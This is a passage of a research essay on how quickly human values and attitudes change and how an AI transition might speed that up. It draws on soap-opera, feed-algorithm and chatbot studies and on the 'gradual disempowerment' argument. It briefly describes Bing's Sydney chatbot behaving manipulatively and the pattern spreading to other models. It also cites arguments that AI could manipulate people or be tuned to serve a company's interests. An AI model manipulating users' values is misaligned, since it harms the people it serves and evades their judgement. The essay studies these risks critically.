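The result is weaker than it first appeared. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the figures, but found no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the panel. The finding on wife-beating also depended heavily on one of its six questions. Jensen and Oster described that question as being about a wife whose family fails to provide jewellery or money, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money or spends it on herself. Without that question, the effect shrinks and is only marginally significant. It disappears if the test is whether a woman rejects beating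 in all circumstances. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warn that the survey had little statistical power to detect effects this small, so its significant results could be due to chance.

The evidence from Brazil covers far more people and a longer period. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) studied the spread of Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas. In 115 of its soaps from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Real Brazilian women averaged 5.8 children in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991.

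Where women could receive Globo, their chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points (6%) lower, about the same effect as two more years of schooling. Births did not fall before the signal arrived. The effect was strongest among women over 25, so the soaps seem to have led women to stop having children sooner rather than to start later.

Other results suggest the content of the soaps mattered. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no significant effect on births. Parents also copied names from the screen. In areas with the Globo signal, the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a current soap character 33% of the time, compared with 8.5% elsewhere, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*.

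But Globo explains only a small part of the fall in fertility. A 6% cut from 5.8 children per woman is about 0.35 children, or an eighth of the fall between 1970 and 1991. The census recorded births rather than attitudes, so the study cannot show whether women came to value large families less or just saw that smaller ones were possible.

Nobody seems to have planned this effect on births. Brazil's military government promoted Globo to unite the country and cared more about settling remote areas than about family planning. But some of the soaps' writers opposed the dictatorship and used their plots to promote new ideas, including women's independence.

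### Social media feeds

A feed algorithm selects posts every time someone opens an app, usually by predicting which ones will get clicks, shares and viewing time. This is much faster than selection through a television schedule. Experiments are needed to test whether selecting posts also changes users' attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) paid 4,965 American users of the social network X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm favoured conservative posts. The table shows the algorithm's effects in percentage points, split by which feed people had been using before.

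| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All three effects of switching the algorithm on were significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. This is likely because, as Gauthier and colleagues found, people who tried the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists and kept following them after they left it. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

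The shift on Zelensky is about 0.32 in log-odds, larger than a year's decline in Quebec's churchgoing. But it was a one-off result of switching feeds, so scaling it up to a yearly rate would be a mistake. The algorithm changed opinions on current events, which are usually easier to shift than values. It didn't significantly change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

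In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving posts hostile to democracy or to the other party far down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Adding more of these posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. Either effect is about as large as the average change in Americans' feelings towards the other party over three years. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study cannot show how long the effects lasted.

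*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings favoured posts that both parties would find valuable, and one added reliable news. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. The overall index of polarization fell by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations, and the rankings had no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

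Reranking feeds for six months did not have a larger effect than reranking them for one week had in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the rankings and measures differed, but Stray and colleagues also suspect that they measured a new equilibrium rather than the start of a longer trend. A constant advantage in the selection equation would keep moving opinion year after year, whereas the feed experiments so far look more like a one-time shift.

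There is also some doubt about what kind of content benefits from ranking by engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a personalized ranking that rewarded engagement increased polarization. But Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, while hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

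### How AI could change what spreads

Culture evolves through variation (people produce new ideas), transmission (they pass them on) and selection (some ideas outcompete others). *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are changing all three. Chatbots pass on ideas, recommendation systems influence whom people learn from, and AI produces new ideas. The researchers' best-known example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it.

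*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports a transmission experiment in which people learned strategies that a machine had discovered and passed them on to others. This happened when the strategies were easy to teach and visibly worked better. The result may not carry over to values, because there is no score to show that one value works better than another.

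*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture has mostly suited people so far because every idea has needed human hosts. Ideas that helped their hosts, such as recipes or ways to settle disputes, tended to spread with them. Ideas that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, in war or otherwise. If AI systems create, choose and pass on much of culture, ideas can spread without people, and this protection weakens. Selection might then favour ideas that are easy for AI systems to understand and reproduce.

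A simple calculation shows how this could happen. (It is an illustration, not their own model.) Suppose that in each round people copy an idea 2% less often than its rival, while AI systems copy it 3% more often. If people do a share h of the copying, the idea's average advantage in per cent is

3 × (1 − h) − 2 × h = 3 − 5h

This is positive when h is below 0.6, so the idea spreads if AI does more than 40% of the copying, even though people still disfavour it.

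But x here is the idea's share of everything in circulation, not the share of people who hold it. AI systems could fill the internet with a view that hardly anyone believes. The argument therefore also depends on whether the ideas in circulation change what people value, and the television and feed studies suggest that they do, though often only slightly.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural evolution by producing and testing many more versions of an idea. In the selection equation, this means more rounds per year, and the advantage could also grow if testing finds more addictive or persuasive versions. They worry that societies, which learned slowly to recognize mass spam emails, would have less time to learn to resist harmful ideas.

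Their main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models were then easy to push into behaving like Sydney. This is evidence that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public text. It doesn't show a change in human values, and people did much of the spreading. Companies also responded by training their models not to behave that way.

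*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) builds on this argument. Sahoo uses the term for a process in which AI gradually takes over the production, selection and discussion of culture, until culture no longer serves people and they can no longer tell. Sahoo also warns that AI trained mostly on material from dominant groups could make culture more uniform. The paper's most important claim is that this kind of cultural change is hard for the people affected to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but if their values change, they judge the result by the new values and may see nothing wrong.

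That is a good reason not to rely on complaints as a warning sign. Surveys that repeat old questions can still record a shift that nobody feels. Sahoo proposes a different measure, an index of how much culture people still make, choose and discuss with one another, and how diverse it is. The index would measure how much of culture AI had taken over, but not whether anyone's values had changed as a result.

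Sahoo also claims that feed algorithms have already radicalized politics and changed election results, but cites only a work from 2014. Experiments on feeds have found less dramatic effects. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change attitudes and that feeds can shift some opinions, but there are hardly any data on the larger claims about AI. Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor *Memetic Capture* measures whether ideas that suit AI systems gain ground among people, or whether harmful ideas spread further as they depend less on human hosts. Both claims remain conjectures about how known mechanisms could combine.

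AI may be less of a break with the past than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes work by Farrell and colleagues (2025), who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which reorganized what people already knew. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies still needed people to produce and pass on ideas, and that AI may not. The disagreement is partly about how independent AI systems will become. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that groups of AI agents already meet the conditions for selection, because they behave differently from one another and successful behaviour can spread among them.

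### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures weakened long before AI. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture across the world. In his view, activists also push for changes that have little to do with whether a culture can survive. And because people are healthier, richer and more peaceful, cultures rarely die, so few of their mistakes are eliminated. Hanson calls this cultural drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks selection between cultures matters more than selection within them, just as selection between species matters more than selection within a species.

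Hanson warns in *Our Big Oops* that lineages with harmful cultures eventually disappear, and he describes how fast-growing groups could take over, as Christians did in the Roman Empire. The selection equation shows that this would be slow. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and doubles every 20 years, while everyone else's numbers stay the same and all the group's children keep its values. Its advantage is ln(2)/20 = 0.035 a year. It grows to 1.4% of the population after ten years and reaches half after about 130. Differences in birth rates therefore help very little in predicting how values will change in a decade.

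Hanson's premise that there are fewer isolated cultures than there were 200 years ago is clearly true. It is less clear that only one culture remains. The World Values Survey shows the values of different regions moving apart since 1981, although Hanson could reply that the elites in those regions have grown more alike. The claim that today's changes are harmful is even harder to test, because the harm may take generations to appear.

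### Values and energy

The historian Ian Morris sees competition as a stronger force. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that the way a society captures energy determines how large and dense it can become, which favours some forms of organization and the values that fit them. Small groups of foragers could not easily support kings or great differences in wealth, and tended to value equality. Farming societies needed people to accept ranks and orders, and most of them came to see hierarchy as natural. Societies that burn fossil fuels do best with educated, mobile workers, and tend to favour democracy and equality between men and women. Societies with less suitable values lost out to others or copied them.

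Morris supports this with a wide range of history and anthropology, and the broad pattern seems real, but his categories are very large and there are exceptions. Classical Athens was a farming society, but its male citizens shared political power, though they also kept slaves. The theory also cannot explain most changes within a decade. People stopped going to church at very different speeds in Quebec and Ireland, though both ran on fossil fuels throughout that period. Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on whether children should learn obedience, though both burn fossil fuels.

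If Morris is right, AI could eventually change which values spread by changing which kinds of society succeed. For example, a state that no longer depended on educated workers would have one less reason to keep them content. This is an extrapolation from three long periods of history, and the theory doesn't specify how much values would change per year.

### Whether people are easy to fool

Most of these arguments rely on the assumption that ideas can spread widely without benefiting the people who adopt them. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes how easily this happens. He argues that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them, because those who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. People compare a message with what they already think, weigh the reasons for it and consider whether they trust the source. When these checks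 fail, people more often reject something true than accept something false. According to Mercier, most propaganda and advertising therefore has little effect, and many of the false ideas that do spread hardly affect how people behave.

Much of the evidence supports this. Nazi schooling worked best in districts where antisemitism was already common, the feed experiments changed attitudes only a little, and most of the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot fades within months. But the checks are weaker when people cannot verify a claim, which may be why chatbots' false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

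Selection also doesn't require people to be gullible. In the town example, a 2% advantage was enough to transform opinion in ten years, and a careful person could easily lean that far towards the more entertaining of two views. Mercier's argument is a better reason to expect few rounds of lasting change than to expect no advantage. It is also mainly about factual claims, and people may adopt a value to fit in with their friends without being deceived.

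People can also notice what a system rewards and choose something else. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave X users controls for the values in their feeds, based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. Someone could ask for more posts that expressed caring and fewer about achievement. The order of posts in the feeds people built barely correlated with X's order (0.06 on average, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that ranking by engagement favours individualistic values such as novelty and pleasure. The low correlation shows that what people click on is a poor guide to what they would choose when asked, but it doesn't establish that engagement ranking favours those particular values.

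Few people will adjust such controls every day, so platforms' defaults matter a lot. The experiment by Stray and colleagues suggests that platforms may lose little by changing them, although commercial competition is often given as the reason they can't. Under the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

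## Estimating value change during a fast AI transition

Nobody has lived through a fast AI transition, so an estimate of how one would change people's values has to start from how fast attitudes have changed before. The table compares the fastest documented cases with the average American attitude. Each rate except that average is calculated from the first and last figures.

| Case | Period | Start and end | Log-odds per year | Main doubt |
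| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attitude in the GSS | 1972–2016 | – | 0.017 | One rich, stable country |
| US support for same-sex marriage, Gallup | 1996–2022 | 27% to 71% | 0.073 | Has slipped since |
| Ireland, weekly Mass | 1973–2008 | 91% to 36% | 0.083 | Different surveys at each end |
| US support for same-sex marriage, GSS | 1988–2016 | 11.6% to 59.2% | 0.086 | Among the largest changes on record |
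| Ukraine, negative attitude to LGBT people | 2016–2024 | 60.4% to 32.1% | 0.15 | Some people may have changed only what they say |
| Republican support for same-sex marriage (downward) | 2022–2026 | 55% to 37% | 0.18 | About 300 Republicans per poll |
| Quebec Catholics, weekly Mass | 1965–1970 | 85% to 65% | 0.22 | Two small polls |
| White evangelicals, an immoral official can govern ethically | 2011–2016 | 30% to 72% | 0.36 | Many probably had one candidate in mind |

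The fast cases are all attitudes or habits, not values in the strict sense. Comparing them with the average also slightly exaggerates their speed, since Rosenfeld's method gives only 0.066 for same-sex marriage.

### Correcting for the choice of cases

These cases are in the table because they were fast, and some of the periods cover just the steepest part of the change. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Republican support for same-sex marriage is back at its 2015 level, so its rate of change over those eleven years is zero. Quebec's rate halves to 0.11 if the period starts in 1957. In Ukraine, support for equal rights rose by 0.22 a year between 2016 and 2025 in one series of polls, but by only 0.05 a year between 2016 and 2026 in a different pair of surveys.

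Over periods of ten years or more, the better-measured cases show fairly similar rates of change. Irish churchgoing fell by 0.10 a year between 1990 and 2006, and American support for same-sex marriage rose by 0.11 a year in its fastest decade, from 39% in 2008 to two-thirds in 2018. About 0.11 a year is therefore a safer estimate than 0.22 for a fast-moving attitude over a decade.

The choice of attitudes matters even more than the choice of years. Only one GSS attitude in a hundred moved by more than 0.066 a year. It is therefore reasonable to put the chance below 1% that an attitude chosen in advance, in a stable rich country, will move at Quebec's pace for five years. The chance is presumably higher in a country going through upheaval, but nobody has repeated Rosenfeld's U.S. analysis for such countries.

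Another way to avoid the bias is to ask how much a transition would speed up change in all attitudes together. If all attitudes changed twice as fast, a view that half the population holds would typically shift by 8 points in a decade instead of 4, and one attitude in twenty would shift by 22 points or more. Attitudes would have to change thirteen times as fast for the average one to reach Quebec's pace (0.22 / 0.017).

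### Three scenarios

The next table shows how far support for two views, one held by 50% of people and one by 88%, would fall at three different rates. The 88% figure is the share of Quebec's Catholics who went to Mass every week in 1957. The middle rate is the fastest in the first table that a whole population sustained for at least five years, which excludes white evangelicals because they are a subgroup.

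| Log-odds per year | 50%, after 5 years | 50%, after 10 years | 88%, after 5 years | 88%, after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.017 (ordinary pace) | 48% | 46% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.22 (fastest sustained pace) | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |
| 0.44 (twice that) | 10% | 1% | 45% | 8% |

Most polls could not detect value change at the ordinary pace even after five years, but at Quebec's pace, a view that nearly everyone holds becomes a minority view within a decade.

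The ten-year figures for the two faster rates exceed almost anything on record. Only answers to the Ukrainian question on equal rights changed at a rate of 0.22 for about nine years, and other surveys disagree most in that case. At the safer rate of 0.11, the two views would be at 25% and 71% after ten years. The 1% and 8% in the bottom row are calculations more than forecasts, because the people most willing to give up a view tend to do so early, as the slowdown in Quebec after 1970 suggests.

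#### What the fastest scenario would require

A fall from 50% to 10% in five years is 40 points. Even with the widest generation gap in the American studies, cohort replacement would account for fewer than four of those points. The other 36 would have to come from adults changing sides, at a net rate of 14 in every hundred every two years, compared with four in every hundred on same-sex marriage.

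Chatbots alone would probably not be enough. In the earlier example of assistants that all lean the same way, opinion moved by about 0.12 in log-odds a year, and even that rested on an untested assumption. Suppose that the rest came from institutional feedback of the kind that may have operated in Quebec, with each loss of support causing a further loss, a fraction f of the one before. Then

0.12 / (1 − f) = 0.44

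and f is 0.73. Schools, employers and media would have to respond so strongly, and so quickly, that each change in opinion brought on another almost three-quarters as large, all within five years and with no effective opposition.

A shift of this size can happen more easily without a change in values. Many people may already hold the new view privately, in which case they can reveal it within weeks. Or the facts may change, so that people with the same values reach a different conclusion, as many British people probably did about bombing German cities. For example, most people might oppose a universal basic income because they think that people who can work should. If AI took most of the jobs, that opposition could collapse within a few years, even if everyone still believed that people who can work should. Anyone who sees a 40-point shift during a transition should check for both explanations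 before concluding that values have changed.

### Why a transition might be faster or slower than the past

The most obvious reason to expect faster value change is constant contact with AI. Quebec's Catholics heard a sermon once a week and Brazilian women watched a soap opera in the evening, but an assistant that helps with work, messages and family decisions can influence someone many times a day. AI also shortens the copying cycle, the time between meeting an idea and passing on a version of it, but this speeds up selection among ideas only if people also reconsider their views more often.

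Institutions may matter more than either. Quebec's government needed more than a decade to replace the Church in schools, hospitals and social services. If AI changed schools, workplaces and public offices within two or three years, the routines that sustain many values would disappear at about the same time, leaving people few familiar places to keep up old habits.

However, AI can do little to speed up generational turnover, and most adults return to their settled dispositions after a change. Most of a chatbot's effect on political attitudes fades within months. If people use assistants that lean in different directions, their opposing effects would cancel much of what remains.

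There is better evidence that values change slowly than that they change quickly, because researchers have measured settled dispositions directly, while the effects of constant AI contact are mostly extrapolated. But the panel studies come from fairly calm times, so their measurements are least reliable for a fast AI transition, when they would matter most.

### The most exposed values

People have few settled dispositions about things that did not exist when they were young. So opinions on whether an AI system can be wronged, whether it is shameful to have one as a partner, or whether a judge may let one decide a sentence are likely to move faster than opinions on abortion. These are also the questions on which AI companies have the most to gain from a particular answer.

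Values that depend on a daily routine come next. Nearly all Americans call hard work important, but their society rewards it with pay, status and companionship. If paid work became scarce, people might first stop working hard, then stop believing that hard work matters, and only last stop calling themselves hard-working. Quebecers gave up Catholicism in the same order. A survey that asked only whether people consider themselves hard-working would miss most of the change.

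Views that rest on claims people cannot check are also vulnerable, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the chatbot experiments. Views that have become a sign of party or national identity are vulnerable too, especially among young people, who account for much of the Republican reversal on same-sex marriage.

In the long panel studies, individuals' views on gender roles and civil liberties hardly changed, and broad priorities such as security or benevolence probably change more slowly than opinions about particular policies. But people can keep supporting a broad priority while applying it differently, as American officials did when they extended the term "military target" to whole cities. Similarly, people could continue to value honesty but stop minding whether a person or a machine wrote an apology.

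### How soon a transition could come

The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI systems can do, tracks progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. AI is also speeding up its own development. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much to research, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's evidence as showing that the company has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.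 Outsiders cannot fully check her reading because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Time horizons describe a narrow kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam argues that the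 gap is widening, so the delay could be longer.

A fast transition could begin within the next five years, so the five-year columns in the scenarios are as relevant as the ten-year ones. But we can't infer much about how fast values will change from a tenfold yearly gain in AI capabilities. American support for same-sex marriage changed by three percentage points between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 polls, while the length of tasks AI could complete multiplied. Values respond to how people and institutions use AI, and both kinds of use lag behind the technology.

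### How well anyone can forecast this

Experts have predicted social change poorly, at least over a year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a test in which 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of American data on up to twelve measures, including support for the two main parties, political polarization and racial bias. In the spring of 2020 the teams predicted each month of the following year. On eight of the twelve measures they did no better than members of the public who saw the same data. They beat all three simple statistical methods (the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend) on only one measure.

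On many measures the teams predicted too little change, because they started from the latest figures just as the pandemic was disrupting normal patterns. Their errors were larger in the first six months than in the next six, when many measures began to return to normal. A forecaster who had extrapolated the first jump would have predicted too much change. During an AI transition, early movements may well be larger than past trends suggest, and some will reverse.

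The teams' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. A second round six months later, with more teams, gave better results, mainly because the teams had data from the pandemic itself. They beat all three simple methods on five measures. So frequent surveys during a transition may improve forecasts more than a better theory beforehand would.

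Psychologists' informal predictions deserve still less weight. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues collected 719 statements that psychologists made in the media early in the pandemic about how people and society would change. Many were outside the speaker's field and relied on intuition or analogy.

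Forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. But most forecasters also expected no large effects on national income or employment by now, and they were right. The technology surprised people far more than its social consequences did, so raising an estimate of value change in proportion to AI's progress would be a mistake.

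AI may soon help with such forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, about what would follow if something else happened, as one of the remaining challenges. How far values would move in a fast AI transition is a conditional question, and AI forecasters have few past cases to train on.

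### A working estimate

Suppose a fast transition makes attitudes move two to four times as fast as they have in the United States. At four times, the average attitude would move about as fast as American attitudes to same-sex marriage did, which seems near the upper limit of what is plausible. This range is a judgement, but it has some support from Latvia, where the index of cultural change after communism was nearly six times the American one. That index does not convert directly into log-odds, however.

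| Speed compared with the GSS | Average attitude | One in twenty moves at least | One in a hundred moves at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 2 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| Twice | 4 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Four times | 8 points | 22 points | 29 points |

The figures are changes over five years for views that start at 50%. For most attitudes, even the bottom row shows only modest change. But in a society that faces a hundred contested moral questions, views on about five of them would move by 22 points or more, enough to turn a 60% majority into a clear minority. People could not reliably predict which five, though newer questions, such as the status of AI systems, should be over-represented among them.

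The estimate assumes that the distribution of rates of change across attitudes keeps the same shape as change speeds up. If AI companies, governments or movements pushed hard on particular subjects, a few attitudes could change much faster while the average rate stayed the same.

### Leaving hard questions for later

Some philosophers want humanity to postpone its largest moral choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that once people are safe from catastrophe, they should undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future is best before they do anything irreversible. The case for waiting is that people today are probably wrong about something important. If Americans had made their marriage laws permanent in 1988, they would have done so when fewer than one in eight supported same-sex marriage.

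The computer scientist Wei Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that AI could corrupt human values intentionally, by manipulating people, or accidentally, by giving them new powers and options faster than their moral judgement can adapt. If so, a public that waits to deliberate may no longer be able to do it well. Robin Hanson's 2021 objection to the long reflection is that preventing irreversible change for so long would require something like a world government with tight control over what people do, which would itself be dangerous.

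The rates give a sense of how much the delay matters. If support falls by r a year in log-odds, a majority of share p lasts for

ln(p / (1 − p)) / r years

A 60% majority lasts 24 years at the ordinary pace of change, but less than two years at Quebec's pace. An 88% majority lasts nine years at Quebec's pace. The result of a vote at the end of a fast transition could therefore depend heavily on the month it was held. Deciding everything now would avoid this, but it would make today's opinions permanent, including those that came from recent party messages.

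A partial remedy is for a country to hold two votes several years apart on anything irreversible, and act only if both give the same answer. At Quebec's pace of change, a view would need 90% support at the start to stay above 50% for ten years. This standard is demanding, but few choices are truly irreversible, and ordinary majorities could still decide the rest.

Another approach relies less on later public opinion. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This might protect against later manipulation, but the extrapolation still needs a starting point, which would be different if people's values had already changed.

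### Corruption or a change worth keeping

People judge a change in their values by the values they now hold, so their approval afterwards is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A useful test has to look at how the change came about.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), asks whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. Someone who learns that they came to support same-sex marriage because they got to know a gay colleague has no obvious reason to reconsider, but someone who learns that a company tuned their assistant to favour its own legal interests has an obvious reason to reconsider the views they got from it. In the chatbot experiment closest to this test, telling people about the intent to persuade roughly halved the effect.

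As a second check, researchers can correct any false claims that changed people's minds and then ask them again. A view that people still hold after the correction may still be mistaken, but it no longer depends on those claims.

The trial proposed earlier, in which groups use assistants with opposite leans, would show the influence of AI most directly. The leans would have had little effect if the groups still reached similar conclusions, but would have largely determined those conclusions if each group moved towards its own assistant's position. A third group that used no AI for moral or political questions would show how far opinion was moving for other reasons. Researchers would have to set up that group early, because people who have avoided AI by choice are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

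AI could also help people deliberate by finding objections or explaining what each side believes, but it may be better at persuading than at judging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. That weakness may not last, because models improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year on another task that calls for judgement, designing new tests for AI.

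None of these checks can establish that a new value is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that we can imagine many wiser versions of a person, that these versions may reach different conclusions, and that nothing may settle which one has authority. Two honest and well-informed groups could reflect for years and still disagree. But the checks can identify changes that depend on deception or concealed influence, and people with very different values have reason to reject such changes.
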